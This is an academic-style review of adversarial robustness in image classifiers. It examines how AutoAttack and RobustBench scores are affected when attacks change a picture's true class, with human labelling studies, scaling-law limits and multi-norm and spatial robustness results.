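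In the first kind, the program attacks the model without considering how the image looks. Attacks on robust models tend to make an image resemble another class, so Addepalli and colleagues assume that these changes may affect what people see. They therefore train the model toward a weighted average of its predictions on the original image and on a more heavily altered one. For example, if the model gives "frog" 0.90 and "deer" 0.05 on the original, and 0.20 and 0.70 on the heavily altered version, then giving the original a weight of three quarters makes the target about 0.73 for "frog" and 0.21 for "deer". The model may therefore become less certain that the image shows a frog.

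The second kind of step searches for changes that mislead the model but leave the image looking much the same. It maximises the loss minus a penalty for visual difference. The penalty is LPIPS, which compares images by a network's internal responses to them. The model must keep its original prediction on these changed images.

The table compares the method with two established ones. PGD-AT is Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, and AWP is a version of TRADES that also perturbs the network's weights during training.

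| Method | Training budget | Ordinary accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Square attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 8/255 | 81.1% | 48.6% | 26.5% |
| PGD-AT | 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.2% | 32.3% |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.9% | 28.5% |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.6% | 40.6% | 24.2% |
| Oracle-aligned | 16/255 | 80.2% | 50.9% | 31.2% |

Doubling the budget lowered PGD-AT's ordinary accuracy by 16 points. The oracle-aligned model almost entirely avoided that loss and came close to the best score at 16/255. Addepalli and colleagues chose the Square attack, a random search that uses no gradients, because they consider its changes visible but harmless.

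It is less clear that the model has learned to respond to real changes of class, because nobody labelled the altered images. In place of human labels, the method uses the model's own predictions in one kind of step and LPIPS in the other. When Addepalli and colleagues removed both special treatments, ordinary accuracy fell by three points, while robust accuracy under a strong gradient attack at 16/255 rose by two. This fits the idea that the full method stops rewarding the model for ignoring real changes, but a general trade-off between accuracy and robustness would produce the same pattern.

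They also noticed that the class seemed to change at smaller budgets in low-contrast images than in high-contrast ones, which makes sense because a faint outline takes less change to erase or redraw. Their method's advantage over AWP was larger on high-contrast images, where they expect most changes to be harmless. They linked contrast to class by inspecting examples themselves, so the link is still a hypothesis about what people would see.

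### Does the same thing happen with photographs?

Critics of the MNIST results usually object that 0.3 and 0.4 are very large budgets, more than nine times the 8/255 that researchers use on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues accept that MNIST can be a poor choice for studying adversarial examples, but they argue that the same trade-off exists for photographs. In their view, it has not appeared yet because nobody can train a model that is strongly robust at budgets large enough to matter.

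Tramèr and colleagues think some proposed defences may already have aimed for too much robustness. Two papers aimed for robustness on CIFAR-10 at 32/255, a budget at which Tsipras and colleagues had been able to blend one class into another. Tramèr and colleagues also cite a change of 16/255 that made a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class. These cases show that large budgets can contain real changes of class, but not that models trained at 8/255 or 4/255 miss any.

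By contrast, Gaziv and colleagues' human study found that one robust ImageNet model was still more sensitive than people to changes in the directions tested, so its changed answers were not invariance errors.

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, looked for changes of any size that models miss in photographs. Their program starts from one photograph, such as a goose, and moves in small steps towards another, such as a Scottish terrier. At each step it removes the part of the move along the gradient, because only that part affects the model's loss when the step is very small. A small correction keeps the model's confidence high. The final image looks like a terrier, but the model still labels it a goose.

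This worked on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the largest pixel difference between a final image and its target photograph averaged 0.046, or about 12 brightness steps. Each final image is therefore also a sensitivity adversarial example if the terrier is the starting point. For the robust ResNet-50, the largest difference was 0.746 and some images kept traces of the goose, so by this measure the robust network detected more of the change.

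A second measure gave the opposite result. Balasubramanian and colleagues mixed each starting photograph with pairs of the final images and recorded the model's average confidence in the original class. The average was 0.83 for the robust ResNet-50 and 0.56 for the ordinary one. For DeiT, which has a different design, robust training lowered the average from 0.68 to 0.59. Neither measure is much evidence about the usual budgets, because the robust networks were trained on perturbations of up to 4/255 and these images differ from the starting photographs by far more than that.

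Tramèr and colleagues mention another result that seems to conflict with theirs. In robust models, it is hard to find two images of different classes that produce nearly the same class scores, while such pairs are common in ordinary models. They reply that their finding concerns only the final label, which can stay the same even when the scores change a good deal.

More recent work on photographs suggests that robust training can make a model more selective. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied all the images to which a network gives a particular label with more than 90% confidence. They sampled these images by starting from random noise and altering it until the network was confident enough, then estimated in how many independent directions the images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they varied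 in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while the dataset's own photographs of one class varied in only 10 to 20, depending on the method.

Across 18 networks, the images assigned to a class tended to vary in fewer directions in networks with higher robust accuracy. The set of images classified as a cat, for example, appears to shrink with robust training, whereas one might expect it to grow if the training simply made networks ignore more changes. Even in the most robust networks, this set was far more varied than the photographs in the dataset.

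This is a useful counterweight to the MNIST results, but it measures something different. A network could avoid labelling most static as a cat and still call a dog a cat when the dog lies within ε of a cat photograph. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which typically give the right label on CIFAR-10 a confidence of only 60% to 70%, compared with 95% or more for ordinary networks. The figure for people comes from clean photographs, but a person would also recognise a cat under a good deal of static, so the set of images that people accept must vary in many more than 20 directions.

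## What does a robust accuracy score measure when some labels have become wrong?

A robust accuracy score counts every successful attack as a failure, whether the model made a mistake or the picture no longer shows its original class. For MNIST, human judges have confirmed that changes within budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 can alter a digit's true class. For photographs at the usual budget, the best evidence comes from people who looked at the pictures that a leading model got wrong on the standard benchmark.

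### How AutoAttack and RobustBench produce a score

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order. The first two, APGD-CE and APGD-DLR, are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. APGD-CE raises the cross-entropy loss, while APGD-DLR uses a margin-based loss. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the model's prediction, and the fourth, Square, uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if the model still gives it the original label after all four attacks.

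The attacks have no settings to tune, so different groups can run the same test. *RobustBench*, the leaderboard's own paper, reports that AutoAttack improved on almost all the evaluations in the defences' original publications.

The score is still only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, since a better attack might succeed where these four fail, and AutoAttack does not estimate the size of the gap. Scionis and colleagues point out that a high score may result from a strong defence or just a weak attack.

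The leaderboard therefore accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence. RobustBench lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated next to each AutoAttack score, and ranks models by the lowest figure. The two are usually the same or almost the same, but the table shows four large exceptions. Three come from MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the internal signals of a trained model. The fourth, Stable Neural ODE, adds a different kind of layer to an existing model. The CIFAR-100 figures come from a separate RobustBench leaderboard.

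| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Model it was built on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, larger model | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, smaller model | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| Stable Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

Under AutoAttack, each defence appeared to improve on the model it was built on. Under the better attack, each scored lower than that model.

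Running fewer attacks or using fewer pictures can also change a score. To save computing time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used three of the attacks on a quarter of the CIFAR test pictures, and its scores were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's.

A proof of robustness can limit how far a better attack could lower the score. One small certified network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard is proven robust on 32.24% of test pictures and has an AutoAttack score of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy, measured against the original labels, must lie between those figures. Most of the leading models have no such proof, so nobody knows how much further a better attack could lower their scores.

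### The leading models in 2026

On 2 April 2026, the highest-ranked CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench under ℓ∞ at 8/255 was one from 2024, with a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an ordinary accuracy of 93.68%. The entry for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 44.04%.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July survey of the leaderboard's models, lists 62.12% as the top robust accuracy for ImageNet under ℓ∞ at 4/255. The model, a MeanSparse version of the Swin-L network, has an ordinary accuracy of 78.80%. Its robust accuracy may be too high, because it was measured with AutoAttack and the other MeanSparse scores fell by two or three points under a better attack.

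The RobustBench leaderboard does not include every strong model. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reported an ImageNet model that beat the previous ℓ∞ record under AutoAttack by 11.4 points, reaching about 71%. Bunzel found that the newest model on RobustBench also dated from 2024, so it may not reflect the best results since then.

### Would larger models reach 100%?

The leading CIFAR-10 model comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know why such a simple problem remained unsolved, and first tested whether researchers had just used too little computing power.

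They trained networks of eight sizes, with 6 million to 316 million adjustable numbers, on up to 100 million synthetic pictures each. Image generators of varying quality had produced the pictures. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test pictures. If the synthetic pictures were as good as real ones, it would be

loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of adjustable numbers and D is the number of training pictures. Making the network or the training set larger shrinks one of the first two terms, but the 0.48 remains. For a network and training set as large as the record model's, the first two terms come to only about 0.16.

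A second fitted formula converts loss to accuracy:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss.

With a loss of 0.48, this gives 89.8%, which is where the predicted limit near 90% comes from. Getting close to that limit would take an enormous amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors available at the time.

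The exact limit is uncertain, because another formula they fitted to the same kind of data leaves a loss of 0.52, which converts to about 87% accuracy. Both predictions are well above the accuracy of any model they trained, and all those models had the same basic design. The fits are good evidence that enlarging these networks brings diminishing returns, but cannot show whether the remaining errors come from the networks, the training method or the labels.

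### Checking the pictures that fooled the model

Bartoldson and colleagues therefore checked the labels. Under AutoAttack, their best model gave the original label to 7,371 of the 10,000 test pictures and a different label to the other 2,629. Three team members and GPT-4, a model that accepts pictures, labelled the attacked versions of those 2,629, each choosing one of the ten classes and reporting low or high confidence. The three people also labelled the unaltered versions.

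An attacked picture counted as valid if at least two of the four annotators gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 pictures were valid and 727 were invalid.

About 39% of the invalid pictures, or roughly 284, were "deceptive", meaning that the model and most of the people gave the same wrong label. In one, a horse had come to look like a dog. The other invalid pictures were "ambiguous" and showed no clear object.

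This is much stronger evidence of label changes at the usual CIFAR-10 budget than studies with larger budgets provided. It also fits Gaziv and colleagues' finding that attacks on robust networks affect people more than attacks on ordinary networks do.

The average person labelled about 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked pictures correctly, or 64%. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also be right about the 7,371 pictures that the model had classified correctly, which gives an estimated human accuracy of 90.46%. This is close to the limit that their formula predicted for networks. GPT-4 labelled 1,160 of the 2,629 pictures correctly, which would give it 85.31% on the same assumption.

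Bartoldson and colleagues make clear that these figures do not measure human robustness. The attack was designed to mislead the network, and an attack designed to mislead people might find many more pictures that people get wrong.

### Three scores from the same results

The model's score depends on how evaluators treat the 727 invalid pictures.

| Treatment of invalid pictures | Counted as correct | Pictures counted | Score |
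|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, as RobustBench does | 7,371 | 10,000 | 73.71% |
| Remove them from the test | 7,371 | 9,273 | 79.49% |
| Count them as successes | 8,098 | 10,000 | 80.98% |

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the examples whose labels have become wrong. Doing so raises the model's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. They conclude that networks are closer to human performance than the usual score suggests.

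The last row gives an upper limit on the model's oracle robust accuracy. If the annotators were right about the 1,902 valid pictures, each still showed its original class, but the model assigned it a different one. These are also mistakes under the oracle definition, so oracle robust accuracy is at most about 81%.

It could be lower even if the annotators made no errors. When an attack produces an invalid picture, the same ball may also contain a valid picture that the model misclassifies. AutoAttack does not look for that picture once it has recorded a success. For the ambiguous pictures, a slightly different change might have caused a misclassification while leaving the object recognisable.

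A larger gap in the evidence is that nobody searched the balls around the 7,371 successes for pictures on which people would change their answer. AutoAttack searched them only for pictures on which the model would change its answer. If 5% of those balls, or about 369, contained an invariance adversarial example, the upper limit would fall from 81% to 77.3%.

The study therefore gives an upper but not a lower limit on oracle robust accuracy. Correcting the labels could leave the score higher or lower than 73.71%.

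Checking only the failures also biases the corrected score upwards, because removing a failure always raises the score and no successes are removed to offset it. Suppose a search had found real changes of class near 27.7% of the successes, the same share as for the failures. Removing all the affected pictures would leave 5,333 successes out of 7,235 pictures, which is again a score of 73.71%. The true share among the successes is probably smaller, because pictures near a class border are more likely to be failures. But the rise of almost six points to 79.49% depends on treating that share as zero.

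Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give another reason not to assume that a robust model agrees with people wherever an attack has failed. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed, then asked sixty people to choose between the two models' answers, with no time limit. Seventeen other robust models from RobustBench, which were not used to make the pictures, matched an individual person's choice 67.3% of the time on average, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time.

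The generator made these pictures from scratch, and Reznik and colleagues selected them for disagreement, so the results do not measure how often models err inside the balls around test pictures. But they show that models with high AutoAttack scores can have different borders between classes from people.

### How reliable are the human labels?

Three people are too few to establish an agreed judgement, and members of the research team are not independent judges. Each labelled 5,258 small pictures over several days and could easily have become tired and made mistakes. They also had to choose a class even when they could see no object.

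The wording of the task may have made the count of pictures that changed class too low. The web page was headed "Guess the perturbed image!", asked for a label that might be hard to "deduce", and showed people their scores as they went. Someone who knows that a picture has been altered, and that the original label is the right answer, may see a dog but guess that it used to be a horse. That guess would count towards making the picture valid, although the oracle would call it a dog.

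The rule for validity was also generous, since a picture counted as valid if one person confidently gave the original label, even if the other two saw something else. Going by the published averages, the typical team member mislabelled about 17% of the valid pictures. Tramèr and colleagues' standard of more than 70% agreement would require all three people to agree, so it would probably leave fewer than 1,902 pictures with their original label. The limit of 81% on oracle robust accuracy would then rise somewhat.

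Other errors have the opposite effect. The rule uses only the attacked version, so a picture that was unreadable before the attack also counts as invalid. CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide, and these 2,629 include the hardest ones for the model. Its ordinary accuracy of 93.68% means that it misclassified 632 of them before any attack. AutoAttack's standard version does not attack pictures that are already misclassified, so the annotators may have seen many of those 632 unaltered.

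People also labeled the unaltered versions, so we can estimate how much of the human shortfall the attack caused. Bartoldson and colleagues report that average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions. People therefore labeled about 89% of the unaltered versions correctly if the drop was 25 percentage points, or about 85% if it was a quarter of the original accuracy. The table splits the 954 pictures by which 90.46% falls short of a perfect score.

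| Reading of "25% lower" | Errors on unaltered versions | Further errors after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percentage points | 297 | 657 |
| A quarter of the original accuracy | 396 | 558 |

The attack therefore accounts for about six of the 9.5 percentage points, and people would have lost the other three or four even without it. Counting only the attack's effect, human accuracy would be about 94%.

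This weakens the argument from the close match between 90.46% and the predicted limit for networks, and the match is probably partly a coincidence. People's errors on tiny, unaltered photographs need not limit a network, because the labels may still be correct and a network can learn to predict them. Bunzel lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 model with 99.5% accuracy.

The estimate of human performance is too high because it rests on the assumption that people would be right about the other 7,371 pictures. If they were wrong about 1% of them, the estimate would fall by another 0.7 points. The assumption matters less for judging the labels, because the model's prediction matches the original label on all those pictures.

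The main finding holds despite these problems. Accuracy fell by at least 21% for each of the three people, and some of the deceptive pictures clearly show the wrong class. But 727 is a rough count, and a larger group of independent annotators who could answer "none of these" might reach a rather different figure.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), a reply to researchers who had broken a defence, describes a much smaller demonstration. The audience at a lecture saw two pictures from successful attacks on the defended model, chose from a short list of classes, and picked the same wrong labels as the model. In one picture, the attack had changed a house into a road. With only two pictures and a limited choice of answers, the demonstration adds little to the estimate of how common such changes are, but it suggests that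 the problem extends beyond Bartoldson and colleagues' network.

In April 2026, RobustBench still made no adjustment for invalid pictures.

### Why the problem grows as models improve

Attacks on weak models rarely change which class people see in a picture, so most of a weak model's failures are genuine mistakes, and a few wrong labels make little difference to its score. As training removes those mistakes, pictures with wrong labels make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

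If the same 727 pictures counted as failures for every model, they would make up 13% of the failures of a model that scored 44.04%, 28% for one that scored 73.71%, and 73% for one that scored 90%. The real share probably rises more steeply, because attacks on the weakest model would produce fewer invalid pictures.

Correcting for invalid failures would probably raise a strong model's score more than a weak one's, so the leaderboard may understate progress since 2018. Removing the same list of pictures for every model would not solve this, because Bartoldson and colleagues' list came from attacks on one model. An attack on another model might produce a valid version of a listed picture or an invalid version of an unlisted one.

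Small differences near the top of the leaderboard are especially hard to interpret. Let q be the share of test pictures whose ball contains a picture that no longer has the original label. If one model leads another by less than 2q, we can't tell from that lead which agrees better with the oracle. If the annotators were right about the 727 pictures, q is at least 7.27% and 2q is at least 14.5 percentage points. In April 2026, the top 36 models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard were all within 14.5 points of the leader. The ranking is probably more reliable than this worst case suggests, since strong models are likely to fail on many of the same pictures. But a lead of half a point could easily come from differences in how two models treat pictures whose labels are wrong.

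A score of 100% is also the wrong target. A model that labeled every picture as people do would be marked wrong on the roughly 284 deceptive pictures, because the test uses their original labels, so it could score at most 97.2%. It could give any answer to the ambiguous pictures, because the oracle assigns them no class. A model that scored above 97.2% would have to give the original label to some pictures that most of the annotators saw as changed.

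Training towards a higher score can encourage the same fault. Bartoldson and colleagues applied the weaker attack they used in training to the horse that AutoAttack had made look like a dog. The result looked partly like each animal, yet adversarial training would still have labelled it "horse". They give only this example and call their results on training pictures preliminary, so it is unclear how often this happens.

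Certified scores avoid the problem of weak attacks but not the problem of wrong labels. If a certificate covered the original label of one of the 284 deceptive pictures, it would guarantee a mistake, as happened with some MNIST digits. A model certified on 32.24% of pictures, like the small network on RobustBench, might have no certificates for deceptive pictures. If a model were certified on more than 97.2%, at least one certificate would have to guarantee a wrong answer.

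## Does robustness inside one ball extend to other changes?

A robust accuracy score covers only the pictures inside one ball, and many pictures outside the ball show the same class. Sharif and colleagues illustrate this with two examples from *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017), in which a network classified a photograph of a dog as a "cat" and one of a horse as a "truck" after each was slightly rotated and shifted. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed in each 32 × 32 photograph. The ℓ2 distance from the original was at least 15.83, more than 30 times the usual budget for CIFAR-10, and the ℓ∞ distance was at least 0.87, nearly 28 times the usual budget.

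The distances are so large because a norm compares each pixel only with the pixel in the same place in the other image. Suppose a black picture contains a vertical white line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall. Moving the line one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels black and 20 others white. The ℓ∞ size of this change is 1, the largest possible, and its ℓ2 size is about 6.3, but a person would hardly notice it.

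The label-preservation assumption would fail if ε were raised until the ball included such pictures. According to Yang and colleagues' measurements, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.87 around a CIFAR-10 photograph would usually contain real photographs of other classes.

### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom and colleagues tested whether training for ℓ∞ robustness also helps with these changes. They rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels in each direction. An angle and two shifts fully describe each change, so they could try every combination of 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, 775 in all. In the "worst" columns of the table, a picture counts as correct only if the network labels it correctly under every change tried.

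| Network | Unaltered | One random change | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 89.8% | 71.0% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞-trained | 98.7% | 88.0% | 34.1% | 72.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 66.2% | 24.7% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained | 80.2% | 58.3% | 59.0% | 21.0% | 6.0% |

Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are largely independent. This fits the CIFAR-10 results, but on MNIST, ℓ∞ training reduced accuracy under the worst shift from 89.8% to 34.1%. They did not test an ℓ∞-trained network on ImageNet, where an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 76.0% to 31.4% under the worst combination.

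The column for random changes is relevant even to readers who aren't concerned about attackers. A single random rotation and shift lowered the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by over 30 percentage points.

These tests also reuse the original label. Engstrom and colleagues judged the changes small enough for the pictures to stay visually similar, but they did not check this with people. Thirty degrees is more than the 20 that Tramèr and colleagues allowed when they rotated digits for their invariance attacks, and a few sloping digits might become ambiguous. Such ambiguity can't explain most of the failures, since shifts of three pixels or less cut the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network's accuracy to 34.1%. Cropping can't explain most of them either, at least on CIFAR-10. When Engstrom and colleagues added a black border to avoid losing any of the photograph, an ordinary network's accuracy still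 fell from 91.8% to 6.6%.

Gradient search did poorly at finding the worst rotation. A gradient attack left the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 62.7% accuracy, while trying every combination of angle and position left it with 2.8%. The loss rises and falls many times as these change, so the gradient search gets stuck on a low peak.

Networks can learn to handle these changes if their training includes them. Engstrom and colleagues made ten random versions of each training picture and trained on the one with the highest loss, which raised worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 69.2%. It rose to about 82% when they trained on a slightly wider range of changes and took a vote over the network's predictions for several randomly moved copies of each test picture.

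### From one norm to another

Robustness under one norm may not even extend to another norm. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove that robustness under one norm can conflict with robustness under another, using Tsipras and colleagues' model with one clear feature and many faint ones. In a version with 10,000 faint features, each with its mean shifted by 0.03 towards the label, the faint features sum to about +300 for one class and −300 for the other.

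An ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can't change the sign of the clear feature, but it can move the sum by 600, which is enough to reverse the sum's sign. An ℓ1 budget of 2 can move the sum by only 2, but it can change the clear feature from +1 to −1. A classifier that uses the clear feature therefore resists the ℓ∞ attack and fails under the ℓ1 attack, while one that uses the sum does the opposite. Tramèr and Boneh show that no classifier can get its average failure rate over the two attacks below 50%, the rate for a classifier that always gives the same answer.

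The proof measures both failure rates against the original labels. If the oracle is a person who sees only the clear feature, an ℓ1 change that reverses this feature also changes the true class. A classifier that uses the clear feature is then right under both attacks. So the theorem shows that a classifier sometimes cannot be robust within both budgets, but this may be because one budget is large enough to change the true class.

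They prove a slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ changes combined with rotations and shifts. Rotations and shifts can hide the clear feature by moving it among the faint ones. For example, a shift of up to three pixels along each axis can put it in any of 49 positions. A classifier can ignore all the positions where the clear feature might be, but then it has to rely on faint features that an ℓ∞ attack can reverse.

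Real networks showed a milder conflict. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used budgets of 4/255 under ℓ∞ and about 7.84 under ℓ1. A network trained only on ℓ∞ changes classified 71.0% of pictures correctly under ℓ∞ attacks, but only 16.4% when the attacker could use either norm. A network trained only on ℓ1 changes classified 53.1% correctly against that second attacker, so robustness can carry over well from ℓ1 to ℓ∞ but badly from ℓ∞ to ℓ1.

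A network trained on whichever attack raised the loss more for each picture scored 61.1%. If the two norms did not conflict, a single network could reach 66.2%, the lower of the two scores that specialised networks achieved against their own attacks. Covering both norms therefore lowered the score by about five points.

On MNIST, the best network trained with the same approach had only about 50% accuracy against three norms, although separate networks resisted each attack well. Tramèr and Boneh traced part of the problem to the first layer, which had learned to subtract ε from each pixel and replace negative results with zero. Most pixels in a digit are black, so an ℓ∞ change of at most ε has no effect on them after this step. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack may push a few pixels well past ε, but the gradient is zero until a pixel gets there, so it can't guide an attack toward those changes. During training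 the network therefore looked robust to all three norms, and only attacks that don't use gradients exposed the weakness.

An attacker can also mix kinds of change, for example by rotating a picture half as far as allowed and then using half the ℓ∞ budget. Tramèr and Boneh compared this with an attacker who could only pick the more damaging of the two changes for each picture. Mixing lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% for one of their CIFAR-10 networks and from 83.8% to 62.6% for one of their MNIST networks. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

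Adding norms to a test can also make wrong labels more common. A picture's label is unreliable on the combined test if its true class can change inside any one of the balls, so the share of such pictures, q, is at least as high as for the worst single norm. Tramèr and Boneh used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST. At that budget, people gave a new label to about a fifth of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues' program had altered, so a perfect classifier would score no more than about 80% on the combined test.

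### Multi-norm training in 2026

Most models on the RobustBench leaderboard are built for one norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten of them under several norms. Their average accuracy across norms was 12.3 points below their ℓ∞ score, and their accuracy under the worst norm was 23.5 points below it. For models trained under ℓ∞, ℓ1 attacks consistently lowered accuracy the most.

Researchers who train for several norms report union accuracy, the share of pictures a model gets right under all the attacks. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) describes a model made of several specialised networks and a component that chooses which to use for each picture. The paper compares it with two other methods under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

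| Method | Union accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Union accuracy, ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust CurveMoE | 18.23% | 39.65% |
| ERMC | 15.86% | 37.52% |
| MSD | 15.21% | 35.84% |

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) introduced MSD. The newest method in this comparison gains only three or four points over MSD, which is seven years old. On CIFAR-100, the newest method still fails under at least one attack for more than 80% of images.

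Union scores from different papers are hard to compare because the budgets vary. *S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty based on the statistics of a network's weights, claims the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets. Both allow an ℓ1 change of 12, but one allows 2/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2, while the other allows 8/255 and 1.5. The larger budgets make the test much harder and also allow more changes that could alter the true class.

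### Changes that the training did not include

Someone who deploys a model can't list in advance every change it will meet. Tests on unfamiliar changes show how much a model has learned beyond its training, provided that people can still recognise the pictures. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) checked whether people could do so under one kind of change. They laid a semi-transparent mask of coloured polygons over photographs from ten ImageNet classes and asked six people to name the objects, with no time limit. Each person saw 25 photographs at each opacity. The table gives accuracy by opacity, on a scale from 0 to 255.

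| | No mask | 64 | 96 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 99.9% | 89.3% | 52.1% | 26.2% |
| ResNet-50, trained on other masks | 99.9% | 99.1% | 97.4% | 87.2% |
| DINOv2-B | 100.0% | 99.3% | 95.8% | 86.5% |

At an opacity of 128, the mask can change a pixel value by about half the range from black to white, which is sixteen times the usual ℓ∞ bound for CIFAR-10. People still classified the images correctly more than 93% of the time, so most of the ordinary network's errors must be real mistakes and not the result of a change in the true class.

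In Zimmerli and colleagues' own results, the mask-trained network and DINOv2-B, a network trained without labels on 142 million pictures, both scored higher than people at an opacity of 64. This contradicts their conclusion that people did better than every model at every strength. The human scores come from 150 answers per level, so 93.3% means ten mistakes, and a six-point lead over the best models is uncertain.

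The mask-trained network scored 87.2% on stronger, six-sided patterns after training only on triangular patterns at an opacity of 64, so its robustness did extend to new changes. Versions of this network handled new shapes, sizes and rotations of the mask, but did worse on colours that were missing from their training.

In the main part of the study, Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 models on masks, colour shifts, new backgrounds, blur, noise and artistic renderings. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a 3.2-point fall in the average success rate of these attacks. But larger models are usually trained on larger datasets, and once the researchers separated the two effects, the fall was only about half a point for ten times more data and 12.5 points for a model ten times larger. The study did not include models trained for ℓp robustness, so the results don't show whether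 such training would have helped.

### Pictures that divide robust models

Reznik and colleagues tested robust models on pictures that were not made by altering photographs. They used four high-scoring ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, all trained at 4/255 under ℓ∞. For each pair of models, they chose two classes, such as lion and race car, and searched for a picture that one model classified as a lion and the other as a race car, both with high confidence.

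The search adjusted 130 numbers that control BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, rather than adjusting pixels directly, so the results contained object-like shapes instead of static. There were 1,008 pictures, three for each combination of six model pairs and 56 ordered class pairs. Ten people judged each picture, choosing between the two classes and saying whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

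On the pictures made to set one model against another, the four models matched a person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of the other nine viewers matched it 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The models did no better when all ten viewers agreed (45.3% to 54.5%) or when a viewer was certain (48.0% to 52.6%). On a measure that also included confidence, the two convolutional networks weakly matched people.

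The two models gave opposite answers on every picture, and each viewer had to pick one of those answers, so every human choice matched exactly one of the two models. The four models' average agreement with the viewers was therefore bound to be about 50%, however well robust models agree with people in general.

The selection did not fix how the matches would be divided among the four models. Reznik and colleagues ran a simulation in which people's preferences followed those of one model. That model matched them 85.5% to 87.9% of the time, and the other three would have averaged about 38%. In the real data no model stood out, and the split within each pair was never more uneven than 58 to 42. So each model makes many confident mistakes on pictures that people classify consistently, and none comes close to substituting for the oracle. The experiment can't show how often such mistakes occur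 on ordinary photographs, because the search targeted disagreements and kept the strongest.

The results for the 17 other RobustBench models are easier to interpret because those models weren't used to make the pictures. They matched people 67.3% of the time, which is well above chance but below the 81.3% rate at which people matched each other. The models agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so they don't share a machine-specific way of classifying these pictures either.

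Even this comparison somewhat favours people, because the search was for pictures that divide models, not ones that divide people. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual observers might have their own blind spots that nobody can target in the same way. Viewers also could not answer "neither", though some pictures were ambiguous.

None of this contradicts the models' robustness scores. Training at 4/255 rewards a model for keeping its answer constant close to each training photograph, but does not directly teach it where the boundaries between classes should be further away.

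### Do robust models see more like people?

Other evidence suggests that adversarial training does bring models closer to human vision. Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks on robust networks change what people see far more than attacks on ordinary networks do. Reznik and colleagues also cite studies in which pictures designed with robust networks controlled activity in the visual cortex of monkeys. In one of these studies, from 2026, robust networks gave stronger control than ordinary ones.

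Reznik and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Golan and colleagues, who made pictures that an ordinary MNIST or CIFAR-10 network and a robust one classified differently. People's labels tended to match the robust network's. When both networks were robust, people often couldn't recognise anything in the pictures, which is why Reznik and colleagues used an image generator.

These findings are compatible with the new ones, because a robust network may respond to many of the features that people use but put the border between two classes in a different place. Two people can likewise agree about which changes make a colour greener but disagree about where blue ends and green begins. Reznik and colleagues tested only robust models, so their results don't show whether ordinary models would have matched people even less often.

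Among the 17 further models, Reznik and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy under a strong gradient attack, which ranged from 42% to 64%, and agreement with people, which ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%. This gives some reason to doubt that a higher robustness score means closer agreement with people, though with only 17 models they could have missed a moderate correlation.

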